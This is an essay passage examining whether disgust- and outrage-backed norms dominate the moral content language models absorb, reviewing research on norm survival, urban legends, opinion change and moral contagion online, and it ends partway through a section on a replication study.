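# Do emotionally charged norms dominate the moral content that language models absorb?

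## The question and what is needed to follow it

Large language models learn to produce text by training on text that people have written. That text contains norms, which are shared rules about what people must, may or must not do. Some norms have a strong emotion behind them, usually disgust or anger, and psychologists have gathered evidence that people remember, repeat and keep these norms more readily than ones that stir little emotion. If emotion influences what people write down, a model trained on their writing might absorb too many emotionally charged norms or give them too much weight, and later training on human preferences might make the imbalance worse.

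Most people accept that they shouldn't spit into a dish others are eating from and that they should file their tax return on time, but only the thought of breaking the first norm disgusts them. Which norm appears more often in a language model's training text, and which does the model learn more firmly?

The rule about filing taxes on time may appear more often in text than the rule against spitting in a shared dish, even if the spitting rule is expressed with more force. Tax offices, accountants and newspapers write about filing deadlines explicitly and at length every year. Hardly anyone writes down that one should not spit in the shared dish, because hardly anyone needs telling. When spitting does appear, it is likely to be in a story with an appalled witness, whose reaction shows how serious the act is.

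### Norms and the emotions behind some of them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. The definition covers rules against theft and breaking promises, as well as rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation. A norm can be a law, as the tax deadline is, but it need not be, and social pressure does much of the enforcing. On an influential account by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, which the entry describes, people who have internalised a norm follow it for its own sake and feel moved to punish those who break it. Any internalised norm therefore carries some emotional charge.

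A norm is emotionally charged if violating it reliably provokes a strong emotion, above all disgust or outrage, independently of the rule itself. The norm against spitting in the dish qualifies because the sight would revolt a diner who had never heard of the rule. The norm against late filing does not, because without the deadline there would be nothing to react to. The philosopher Shaun Nichols uses the term "affective resonance" for the fit between a norm and an emotion people already have towards the forbidden act. Charge comes in degrees, and a small change in the act can alter it. A billionaire who hides income from the tax office will anger many people who don't care about a late form.

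Disgust is a response to contamination or degradation, such as bodily waste, disease and rot, and by extension to acts that people see as defiling. Outrage is anger at someone blamed for a wrong. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, gives a three-part definition of outrage that people used to label tweets. The person is reacting to a perceived violation of their own morals; they feel emotions such as anger, disgust and contempt; and they blame someone, hold them responsible or want to punish them. Outrage in this sense presupposes a moral standard, whereas disgust can come before any rule. For outrage, then, "independently of the rule" has to mean that people would react to something in the act, such as an injured victim or a cheat's profit, even without a specific prohibition. Because the definition includes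 disgust, a count of outraged posts will include some disgusted ones.

Anger and disgust also seem to lead people to do different things. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) had 257 Dutch adults report the norm violations they encountered over two weeks, which came to 1,507. Anger was associated with harsher punishment of every kind, while disgust was associated specifically with indirect punishment, such as gossip. That difference could matter a good deal for what gets written down, because gossip spreads word of a violation to people who were not there, whereas a confrontation may end the matter on the spot. The study is correlational and relies on self-reports, so it cannot establish that disgust causes gossip.

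Disgust and anger are hard to separate in experiments. A pilot study in *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger* used short stories designed to provoke one emotion or the other, but the moral disgust stories provoked as much anger as the moral anger stories. When the experimenters made a character responsible for a disgusting event, readers found the same event both more disgusting and more infuriating. Anger is also more closely tied to moral judgment. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, disgust lost much of its association with judgments of wrongness once the researchers controlled for anger, while anger kept its association when they controlled for disgust. If an experiment reports an effect of "disgusting" moral content, part of that effect may therefore come from anger.

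Much of the research on moral text classifies it using moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists the theory's five concerns and the emotions typical of each. Care goes with compassion for the victim and anger at the perpetrator; fairness with anger, gratitude and guilt; loyalty with group pride and rage at traitors; authority with respect and fear; and purity, also called sanctity, with disgust. Later researchers have proposed other concerns, such as liberty.

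*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* gives reasons not to treat a count of purity language as a measure of disgust. In one experiment it discusses, fear, anger, grief and disgust all made emotionally sensitive people condemn both cannibalism and theft more harshly, and general arousal accounted for the whole effect. In other work, anger predicted condemnation of eating a pet dog better than disgust did. Coders also classify a good deal of religious talk as purity language, though a remark about faith need not evoke disgust. The share of text in each moral foundation is therefore at best a rough proxy for emotional charge.

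### How developers build a language model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus, filter it, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that came next slightly more probable. Nobody has to mark which passages are moral. The model picks up norms as a by-product, because it helps to have captured how a grandmother would react when predicting what follows "he spat in the soup, and his grandmother". The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

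Everything after that is post-training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, they use pairs of answers to the same request, labeled by which one a person or another model preferred, and make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Some developers first train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, while others adjust the language model on the pairs directly. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the kinds that scored high more likely.

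Few developers publish their full training recipe. The Allen Institute for AI did so in *Olmo 3* (2025), and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the quantities for a version with seven billion parameters. Its base model trained on about 6 trillion tokens of general text and a further 100 billion of selected text. The instruction-following version was then tuned on about 2.3 million examples in one round and 2.2 million in a second, followed by about 260,000 preference pairs, before reinforcement learning. Even on a generous assumption of a thousand tokens per pair, the preference data is less than a twenty-thousandth the size of the pretraining text. But it directly affects which answers the model gives, so its size is a poor guide to its influence. The tuning data is also not a clean record of human feeling, because the instruction examples include material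 from OpenAI's GPT models and a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs.

### The argument as a chain of claims

The worry about charged norms is really six claims.

1. Charged norms survive better among people than other norms do. They may have no such advantage outside the laboratory, where law, habit and convenience also keep norms alive.
2. They spread faster online. Research on "moral contagion" finds that people share messages with more moral-emotional words more often, but a post can spread widely without winning anyone over to the norm behind it.
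3. Pretraining corpora over-represent them. A corpus also holds manuals, encyclopedias and computer code, and developers filter out some of the most heated text.
4. Models learn norms in proportion to exposure. A model might instead learn a norm well from modest exposure and gain little from the millionth angry post.
5. Preference data adds to the effect. People who compare answers may prefer the calmer one.
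6. The trained model shows the excess and extends it to new cases. It might describe charged norms accurately when asked and still not lean on them when it gives advice.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, and a reduction at one step can cancel amplification at another. Suppose, for illustration, that charged norms make up 10% of the norms people voice in conversation. Online sharing doubles that to 20%, the large amount of unemotional text in the corpus and the developers' filters reduce it to 5%, and preference training doubles it to 10%. The finished model ends up with the same share as conversation, even though two of the three steps amplified charged norms. Amplification at a single step is therefore weak evidence about the finished model. Preference training alone could also tilt the model far enough for charged norms to dominate, even if the first three claims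 were false.

### Four things "dominate" could mean

Charged norms might dominate by number, if a model had absorbed more distinct charged rules than uncharged ones. This is the least likely version, because a tax code, a highway code and an office handbook together hold thousands of rules that stir little emotion. Charged norms might dominate by share of text even if they are few, because one violation can set off a huge number of posts. They might dominate by weight in the model's judgments. A test of this would pit a revolting but harmless act against a dull breach of procedure that costs strangers money, and check whether the model condemns the revolting act more severely than it should. They might also dominate by influence on new cases. When no settled rule covers a case, such as meat grown from human cells, a model might reason from disgust where it could have reasoned from harm or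 consent.

Knowing a norm is separate from all of these, and current models predict the uncharged ones well. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios. The behaviours included spitting, belching and farting, but also reading, writing and talking. They had 555 Americans rate how appropriate the behaviour was in a sample of the scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 9, and had models predict the average ratings. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings, and three later models did better than at least 96% of participants. GPT-4.5's ten largest errors mostly concerned mild behaviours such as reading, running and waving, and none involved spitting or farting. For example, it predicted 2.73 for reading in church, which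 people rated 6.43 on average. This pattern may suggest that GPT-4.5 learned the charged norms better, but ten cases are few, and acts that people dislike almost everywhere may simply be easier to predict.

A larger comparison found a similar pattern. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared four models' judgements with ratings of 150 scenarios from 90 societies. The models were poor at identifying which societies disapprove of which behaviours, except where respondents tended to object to the behaviour as vulgar, as with kissing and flirting. The partial correlation between a scenario's vulgarity and the models' accuracy was between .48 and .54. They suggest that people may discuss such differences more explicitly in text, as the exposure claim would predict. However, vulgarity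 is milder than disgust. All four models had also been post-trained, so the result cannot be attributed to the corpus.

Neither study addresses weight. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) comes closer by testing how models expect onlookers to react when someone breaks a norm. Open-source models over-predicted disgust by up to 16% and anger by up to 27%, while closed models over-predicted contempt for strangers and distant acquaintances by up to 18%. The open-source models also rated the violations as more wrong than people did, which their predictions about onlookers would not show on their own.

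### Over-represented compared with what?

Whether charged norms are over-represented depends on the baseline, and different baselines can give opposite answers. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023) reports estimates that differ widely. In an earlier study it cites, people prompted at intervals through the day reported something morally relevant in 28.9% of episodes. Participants in the 2023 research guessed that about 21.5% of their conversations touched on morality. But when the team coded some 51,000 snippets of recorded talk, only 4.7% had moral content, and in about 112,000 Facebook posts the figure was 2.2%. *Morality across time* (Messina, Cardenas-Egúsquiza and Berntsen, 2026) describes earlier work on memory, in which about a quarter of the memories people retrieved in response to cue words had moral content, rising to more than half when the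 prompts asked for personally relevant memories.

If 10% of the documents in a corpus contained a moral remark, the corpus would underrepresent moral content compared with the moral episodes people report, at about a third of that rate. It would overrepresent moral content compared with recorded talk, at twice the rate, and compared with Facebook posts, at more than four times the rate. The unit of counting also matters, because the Facebook posts averaged under 30 tokens and a long article has far more room for a stray moral comment.

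The mix of moral concerns differs between Facebook and recorded speech, as does the total amount of moral content. Fairness made up 47.5% of the moral content on Facebook, far more than purity, but purity was more common than fairness in the recorded speech. Atari and colleagues attribute this largely to one group of participants, who wore the recorder before and after a meditation course. These figures don't separate emotionally charged norms from uncharged ones, so they can't serve as the missing baseline without further work.

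Text also departs from life in a systematic way that linguists call reporting bias. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of breathing, which people do constantly but rarely mention because it is too obvious. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) notes that "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". It studies models that learn from captioned images and argues that more captions of the same kind do not make up for what captions habitually leave out. Norms should be open to the same bias. Millions of people file their tax returns on time and rarely post about it, so we would expect any written record to mention violations more often than compliance, even if disgust had no effect.

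The right baseline depends on the complaint. If the complaint is that models misdescribe public morality, they should be compared with surveys of the norms people hold. If it is that models give bad advice, the better comparison is with the norms people live by, or would endorse after some thought. Finding out whether training itself distorts anything requires comparing the model with its own corpus, because a model that faithfully reproduced a lopsided corpus would not have added to the imbalance.

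## How disgust helps a norm survive among people

Shaun Nichols's idea of affective resonance concerns which norms last and leaves open where they come from. Suppose each generation in a community teaches its children most of the rules it inherited, sensible or arbitrary, and drops a few. Nichols proposes that a rule is more likely to survive if it forbids something that already upsets people. A parent who has forgotten the reason for the rule will still wince at the act and tell the child to stop.

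The proposal is part of a wider theory of moral judgment, which Neil Levy describes in his 2005 review of Nichols's book *Sentimental Rules*. On this theory, people judge an act to be wrong in the full sense when they hold a rule against it and also react to it emotionally. Tax evasion breaks a rule but provokes little feeling, so people don't feel that it is especially wrong. Other emotions can support a rule in the same way as disgust. Nichols uses our aversion to harm, for example, to explain how norms against harming others have developed over the centuries.

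### Erasmus's rules for boys

In *On the Genealogy of Norms* (2002), Nichols tested the idea on rules from Erasmus's sixteenth-century book of manners for boys, a list of old norms that nobody had drawn up with his hypothesis in mind. Some of the rules forbid acts that would disgust most people today, such as wiping your nose on your clothes. Others have nothing to do with disgust, such as the rule to lay your napkin over the left shoulder or arm. Modern coders judged whether each forbidden act was disgusting and whether the rule still held. The rules against disgusting acts were much more likely to have survived than the others.

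Starting from an old list was a good choice, because a count of how many present-day norms involve disgust would leave out the norms that have disappeared. The inference from the list to Nichols's conclusion is less secure, for several reasons.

The rules are not independent of one another. In a passage reproduced on the website Ellopos, Steven Pinker argues that some three dozen old etiquette rules express a few principles, such as controlling one's appetites and keeping one's distance from one's animal nature. A child who has absorbed those principles doesn't need to be taught separately not to blow their nose into the tablecloth. If the principle about animal nature survived for some reason other than disgust, a dozen rules about bodily fluids would have survived with it. Counting each of those rules as separate evidence that disgust helps norms survive would therefore overstate the evidence.

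A rule can also seem to disappear when only its wording has changed. In *The Decline in Shared Collective Conscience*, Abrutyn and Carter compared past and present American etiquette manuals to test Émile Durkheim's theory that norms become more general as societies grow more complex. The manuals' language and presentation had changed, which they took as a sign of a wider change in norms. But an old rule about reaching across the table may survive as part of a general instruction to be considerate, and a coder who looks for the specific rule will count it as lost.

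A more serious worry is that the disgust may have come after the norm. According to *Did Kant suffer from misophonia?*, people in the Middle Ages considered spitting on the table inappropriate but tolerated it, and it became repugnant only as it disappeared. If disgust works this way, coders who grew up under a surviving rule will find violations disgusting because the rule survived. The coding would then show the same correlation even if disgust had done nothing to preserve the rules. Levy similarly notes that, until relatively recently, etiquette manuals advised polite people to spit on the ground and blow their noses on their fingers.

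This objection seems strongest for borderline cases such as slurping. Etiquette alone is a less plausible cause of people's revulsion at a stranger's mucus on their food. A better test would use disgust ratings from people who never lived under the surviving rules, such as Erasmus's contemporaries or members of societies with different table manners.

Besides disgust, regard for self-control and concern about health may have kept the rules alive. The sociologist Norbert Elias, who documented the tightening of European hygiene norms, attributed it to the growing value people placed on self-control. His account fits a study of 56 countries described in *Global sex differences in hygiene norms and their relation to sex equality*, in which societies that put more weight on self-control were usually less tolerant of spitting and unwashed hands. The paper also points to germ theory, which gave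 campaigners in the United States and Europe a medical case against spitting from the late nineteenth century. Health is unlikely to be why the rules began, because Elias noted that the old etiquette books rarely mention it, but it could explain why a rule against spitting outlived a rule about napkins.

First Things' *History of Disgust* reports Martha Nussbaum's objection that Elias's history is too short, since Roman sanitary practices were in many respects ahead of Britain's until very recently. This is imperfect evidence about norms, because sanitation also depends on plumbing and money, but it suggests that standards of cleanliness can collapse as well as rise. A study that begins in the sixteenth century would miss an earlier collapse.

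Nichols's result is therefore good evidence that disgust and survival go together in European manners. It is weaker evidence that disgust caused the survival.

### Why people pass on disgusting stories

Experiments can settle the direction of causation, because the experimenter decides how disgusting the material is. In *Emotional Selection in Memes*, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) used urban legends, which are stories people tell as true, such as the one about the man who finds a dead rat in his soda bottle. They proposed that such stories succeed partly through "emotional selection", in which people keep and repeat the versions that reliably produce an emotion, whether or not they are the most truthful.

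In their first study, 63 Duke University students rated 112 legends, 76 of which the experimenters had chosen because they contained a disgusting element. At least eight students rated each story for the emotions it caused, its plausibility, its quality as a story and their willingness to pass it on. Disgust had no clear effect on that willingness when the analysis included only emotions. When the analysis also accounted for plausibility and usefulness, students were more willing to pass on more disgusting stories, and the effect remained after further controls for plot and characters. The effect was modest, since a story that was 1.5 points more disgusting on the seven-point scale scored only about 0.2 points higher on willingness to pass it on. Interest and plausibility both had larger effects.

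The second study was an experiment in which Heath and colleagues took 12 of the disgusting legends and wrote a milder and a stronger version of each. In the mild version of the soda story, the man notices a bad smell and drinks nothing. In the original, he drinks half the bottle before he sees the rat, and in the strong version he swallows pieces of it. Each of 42 students read all 12 stories at one level of disgust.

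| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Mild version | Medium version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Anger | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Belief that it actually happened | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Willingness to pass it on | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

Students were more willing to pass on the strong versions even though they found them harder to believe. They preferred the strong version to the mild one for 10 of the 12 stories. Anger and sadness rose along with disgust, a common problem in separating these emotions, but the effect of the strong versions persisted when the analysis controlled for the other emotions. Willingness hardly differed between the mild and medium versions, so a little extra disgust may have no effect. Even the strong versions averaged 3.4, below the midpoint of the scale, so students would, on balance, have kept most of these stories to themselves.

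People may not repeat the stories they say they would, so for the third study, Heath and colleagues counted how many of ten urban-legend websites carried each of the 76 disgusting stories. They also counted how many of seven kinds of disgusting element each story contained, such as contact with bodily substances or eating something unsuitable. With each additional kind, the chance that one more site would list the story rose by about 20%. But disgust and the other factors together explained only about 7% of the variation in how many sites carried a story. Since every story in the sample was disgusting to some degree, the study doesn't show whether disgusting legends appear on more sites than other legends. In a random sample of 100 legends, only about a quarter disgusted the raters.

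A story can win or lose at more than one point on its way from person to person. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas separated three of them in *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats* (2014). As Stubbersfield (2022) explains in a review of this research, people first choose which material to attend to, then store it in memory and retrieve it, and then choose what to tell others. Heath and colleagues had asked only about the last choice. Eriksson and Coultas reported emotional selection in all three phases, and this matters because the advantages multiply. If a disgusting version were 10% more likely than a bland one to get through each phase, it would be 33% more likely to get through all three. (The 10% is an invented figure.)

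It is uncertain how far the result generalises. Duke undergraduates are an unusual group, and Eriksson, Coultas and the psychologist Mícheál de Barra later reported differences between cultures (*Cross-Cultural Differences in Emotional Selection on Transmission of Information*, 2016).

The larger problem for Nichols's account is that these experiments tested legends rather than norms. Heath and colleagues found that stories with a moral lesson were no more likely to be passed on than stories without one. People could retell the story of the rat in the bottle for centuries without teaching anyone a rule or becoming stricter about what they drink. To support Nichols fully, an experiment would have to vary how disgusting a violation is and then measure whether people remember, teach and enforce the rule against it. The legend experiments do show that disgust can help content spread, which is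 one step of his argument.

### How a small advantage compounds

The experiments measure a single act of transmission, but a norm has to survive many generations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a charged norm survives each generation with probability 0.98 and an uncharged norm with probability 0.93. After sixteen generations of thirty years, roughly the time since Erasmus, 72% of the charged norms (0.98<sup>16</sup>) and 31% of the uncharged ones (0.93<sup>16</sup>) would remain. A manual that began with 30 charged rules and 70 uncharged ones would have about 22 of each left, so the charged share would have risen from 30% to half. Hardly anyone would notice the change, since the ratio of charged to uncharged rules would rise by only about 5% in each generation.

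By the same arithmetic, the ratio would rise 188-fold over a hundred generations, or some 3,000 years, which lends support to an objection from Levy. Levy argues that the mechanism is "too successful", because if emotional backing gave norms even a small advantage, those norms should have prevailed almost everywhere long ago, and societies should now have much the same rules. Instead norms vary widely, and the West seems to have adopted many of its norms against disgusting acts fairly recently. Nichols argues that norms against harm spread slowly because they were impractical while animals were dangerous and corporal punishment had no effective alternative, but Levy finds no similar explanation for norms against disgusting acts.

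Part of the answer may be that communities keep adding norms. If each generation adds equal numbers of charged and uncharged norms, each stock grows until losses match additions. With the illustrative survival rates, the charged stock levels off at 50 times the number added per generation (1 ÷ 0.02) and the uncharged stock at about 14 times (1 ÷ 0.07). The ratio then stays at 3.5 to 1 instead of continuing to rise. If the community adds ten uncharged norms for every charged one, as a society with tax and traffic rules easily might, uncharged norms eventually outnumber charged ones by nearly three to one. So even a lasting survival advantage does not guarantee that charged norms become the majority. The additions don't explain why Western norms against spitting came so late, so Levy's objection stands on that point.

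Constant survival rates are also a simplification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative cognition describes other influences on which norms people adopt, including their tendency to copy most of their community and people with high status. People also seem to remember information about norms better than other information about behaviour, which would help emotionally neutral rules as well as those backed by disgust. A rule about napkins may have disappeared because fashionable people stopped following it, and copying the majority could keep a pointless rule going long after anyone felt strongly about it.

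### Purity-based prohibitions that lost ground

Public opinion over the past half-century suggests that disgust does not protect norms in general, because prohibitions that people defend by calling an act impure or disgusting have not been among the most durable. In 2019, Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and Kimmo Eriksson used decades of American polling to study changes in opinion on 74 issues, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. The more strongly an opinion was connected to arguments about harm and fairness, the more likely it was to gain support, and the faster it gained. Supporters of same-sex marriage appealed to fairness while opponents appealed to authority and purity, and opinion moved quickly towards the supporters. Nautilus' *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism Effective?* notes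 that considerations of harm and fairness are much less clear-cut on abortion rights, affirmative action and suicide.

In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) explain changes in moral norms by proposing that some arguments reach more people than others. They call arguments from harm, fairness and liberty "individualizing", and arguments from loyalty, authority and purity "binding". The purity arguments include "we should avoid doing anything disgusting". They assume that individualizing arguments can persuade almost anyone, whereas binding arguments persuade only moral conservatives. Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine issues in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, and their results broadly support this assumption.

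The mathematical model is short. Call the position with the better individualizing arguments the favoured position. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold it, *q* the share of liberals in the population, and *p* = *ql* + (1 − *q*)*c* the share of everyone who holds it. At each step a person has a small probability *d* of hearing an argument for another person's opinion. If the opinion differs from their own, they switch with probability *s*, except that liberals leave the favoured position with the lower probability (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* measures how much better its arguments are. The changes in one step are then:

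- for liberals, *ds*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)];
- for conservatives, *dsq*(*l* − *c*).

If both groups start evenly divided, the share of liberals who hold the favoured position (*l*) rises by *dsa*/4 in the first step, while the share of conservatives who hold it (*c*) does not change. From then on *l* exceeds *c*, and conservatives start to follow because they meet more and more people who hold the favoured position and hear its arguments more often. An earlier conference abstract, *Trends in public opinion explained by the moral psychology of liberals and conservatives*, describes conservatives as constantly catching up.

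The 2025 study tested the theory more widely with international surveys, which began in the 1980s, on 33 moral issues in 94 societies. A separate group of 965 people in the United States and Greece rated which arguments applied to each side of an issue. An opinion's advantage in individualizing arguments correlated at 0.63 with its rate of change. For binding arguments the correlation was −0.65, so opinions with the stronger binding arguments tended to lose support. Views on homosexuality changed the most. The odds that a person called it justifiable nearly doubled each decade, which would raise acceptance from 20% to about 32% in ten years.

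These findings are strong evidence that support from purity arguments is not enough to preserve a norm. They are less direct evidence about disgust, because the binding score combines purity with loyalty and authority, and the purity arguments include doing what God would approve of. The two correlations are also not independent evidence, because on issues such as same-sex marriage the side with the better individualizing arguments usually has the weaker binding ones. The theory also fails conspicuously on immigrants' rights. Individualizing arguments favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, yet support for equal rights fell, possibly because immigration was rising.

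Survey questions are also a biased sample of norms. Pollsters ask about matters on which people disagree, so they don't regularly ask whether it is acceptable to spit in the soup. Surveys therefore include few of the disgust-backed norms that almost everyone still accepts, and the survival of those norms is the evidence that would support Nichols's account.

### Manners and contested morals

The two findings are compatible if disgust protects a norm mainly when nobody has a good argument against it. For example, no one argues for a right to wipe their nose on the tablecloth, and concern for the next diner supports the same norm that disgust does. In disputes over sexual morality, however, the people a norm restricts can appeal to liberty and fairness, and its defenders may have little to answer with except disgust.

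Survey evidence on everyday behaviour fits this picture fairly well. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms and compares the answers with data from twenty years earlier. Norms had become more permissive overall, but less permissive towards the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Societies with more individualizing morality are especially permissive about vulgarity, so a worldwide shift towards that morality alone should have relaxed norms against vulgar behaviour. The tightening of norms against the most vulgar acts therefore suggests another cause. Disgust is a plausible candidate, though vulgarity is only a rough stand-in for it.

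Harm to bystanders explains much of the change in manners without any appeal to disgust. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023), in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, compared ratings of 14 behaviours from 1974 and 2023. Americans had become less tolerant, especially of fighting, arguing and other behaviour that is loud, aggressive or takes up space. The comparison over time provides little evidence about disgust, because it covered only 14 behaviours and only belching was at all likely to disgust people.

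Their 2023 ratings of a larger set of behaviours are more suggestive. On average, people rated spitting as less loud, less aggressive, less intrusive on space and slightly more pleasurable than arguing. All four differences should make spitting more acceptable than arguing, yet it scored lower for appropriateness, at 1.36 against 2.21 on a scale from 0 to 9. Disgust would explain the gap, but so would fear of infection.

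Strimling and colleagues doubt that intuitive reactions matter much for long-term change, because it is unclear how they would push a whole population in any one direction. Emotional selection gives one possible answer. If people in general remember and repeat the violations that disgust them, the population will drift towards the norms against those violations even if nobody argues for them. The direction of the drift would depend on how widely people share the disgust. If acts become more repugnant as people see them less, that disgust may fade when people see them more often. A successful campaign for gay rights could then weaken the disgust itself by making gay couples a familiar sight, as well as defeating the argument from disgust.

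Norms can also keep their emotional backing as purity arguments decline. An argument from harm often works by making people angry on behalf of a victim, and on Nichols's theory this anger can sustain a norm just as disgust can. Opinion on adultery shows how hard it is to separate the two influences. In one of the two international survey series, adultery became less acceptable even though individualizing arguments were almost evenly balanced between the two sides. Anger on behalf of the betrayed spouse might explain that, but answers to a similar question in the other series barely changed, so the evidence is weak.

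Under the illustrative survival rates, argument could easily outweigh disgust. Suppose a sustained campaign reduces a charged norm's chance of surviving each generation from 0.98 to 0.90. After sixteen generations, 19% of such norms would remain, compared with 31% of the uncharged norms that nobody had attacked.

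## How outrage spreads online

A revolting story posted online may reach thousands of strangers by the evening, far more than the few friends who would hear it over dinner. Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel (2020), in *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*, give the example of a user with 1,000 followers. If a tenth of them share a message with 1,000 followers of their own, it reaches about 100,000 people in two steps. Even a slight preference for sharing one kind of message could therefore change what many people see, and research on moral contagion suggests that people do prefer to share messages that express moral emotion.

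### Counting words on Twitter

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted words from two existing dictionaries, one moral and one emotional. They classed the 329 words found only in the moral dictionary, such as "duty", as distinctly moral, and the 819 found only in the emotional one, such as "fear", as distinctly emotional. The 159 words in both, such as "hate", counted as moral-emotional.

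The word lists are crude. "Compassion" is a moral-emotional word, so a high count doesn't always mean outrage, and "diabolical" isn't on the list. A count also doesn't show whom or what the writer is condemning.

For each topic, Brady and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts how many times users retweeted a message, meaning that they passed it on to their own followers:

log(expected retweets) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> × moral words + *b*<sub>2</sub> × emotional words + *b*<sub>3</sub> × moral-emotional words + controls

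The regression controlled for the account's number of followers, whether Twitter had verified the account, and whether the tweet had a link, image or video. It was a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary as widely as retweets. At least 70% of the tweets on each topic got no retweets, and a few got very many.

Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the expected number of retweets, each extra moral-emotional word multiplies that number by the same factor, *e* raised to the power *b*<sub>3</sub>. This factor is called the incidence rate ratio. A ratio of 1 means no association, 1.20 means 20% more retweets per word, and 0.90 means 10% fewer. At 1.20, if a tweet with no such words has 10 expected retweets, a similar tweet would have 12 with one and 14.4 with two. The ratio comes from observational data, comparing different tweets that are alike on the other variables.

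The ratios were 1.19 for gun control, 1.17 for same-sex marriage and 1.24 for climate change, an average of 1.20. Distinctly moral words made little difference (0.98 to 1.04), and distinctly emotional words made a difference on only two of the topics (1.00 to 1.15). The association was stronger among users on the author's own political side than among their opponents, although the estimate for same-sex marriage was too uncertain to confirm a difference.

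Positive moral language sometimes spreads more than outrage does. In tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets, and each negative one with 13% fewer. The tweets date from late 2015, a few months after the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage, when most posts about it were favourable. In tweets about climate change, negative words were associated with more retweets, while positive ones had no clear association.

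### The letters x, y and z

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results from the original data but had less success when they applied the same word lists to six other collections of tweets. For comparison, they also tested a deliberately absurd predictor, the number of x's, y's and z's in a tweet.

| Subject of the tweets | Number of tweets | Ratio per moral-emotional word | Ratio per x, y or z |
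|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.15† | 1.08† |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91† | 1.13† |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | 1.28† | 1.12† |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02 | 1.01† |
| Brexit | 5,660 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Women's March | 3,778 | 1.01 | 0.89† |

† Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in two of the six collections, and the letters did so in four. When each was used as the only predictor, the letters did better in five. The figures in the table leave out controls such as the author's number of followers. With the 2017 controls added, the ratio for moral-emotional words fell to 1.01 in the COVID-19 collection. It stayed at 1.27 in the collection about the Mueller report, which covered the investigation into Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The other four collections lacked the data needed to add the same controls.

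In a collection of 150,000 tweets, almost any slight difference between popular and unpopular tweets will pass a significance test, even a difference in the number of x's, which nobody thinks makes people share them. Longer tweets, for instance, tend to contain more of every letter and more words of every kind. Controls don't reliably solve the problem, because researchers have to choose them and the choice affects the result. Burton and colleagues reran the analysis on the three largest collections, varying the controls, including length, and whether they included the most-shared tweets. The typical association with sharing was positive in all three collections for the letters, but for moral-emotional words it was positive in two and slightly negative in the third, #MeToo.

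This shows that statistical significance is weak evidence in data of this kind, but it doesn't show that the association with moral-emotional words is accidental. There are independent reasons to expect people to notice and share such words, and Burton and colleagues accept that laboratory work seems to support moral contagion. The #MeToo result is harder to dismiss because it comes from a large collection of tweets on an obviously moral subject, the movement against sexual harassment and assault. Each moral-emotional word in those tweets was associated with 9% fewer shares. Poor measurement doesn't obviously explain this result, since the same dictionaries predicted people's judgements of moral expression fairly well in another set of #MeToo tweets, although they did no better than chance on a set of hate speech.

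Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2019) pointed out in *How Real is Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks?* that like-minded people tend to follow each other. Suppose supporters of gun control write angry tweets, and most of their followers also support gun control. Those followers may retweet the angry messages because they agree with them, and might have retweeted calm ones just as often, so retweet counts can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the audience.

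### The replication and the pooled estimate

Brady, Rathje and colleagues replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025). They ran a preregistered replication, committing to their analysis in advance, on 849,266 messages. Tech Policy Press' *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook Twitter*, which covered an early version, lists the topics as Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court, the border wall, the ban on transgender soldiers, the death of George Floyd and pandemic masks. Each moral-emotional word in a message was associated with 15% more shares.

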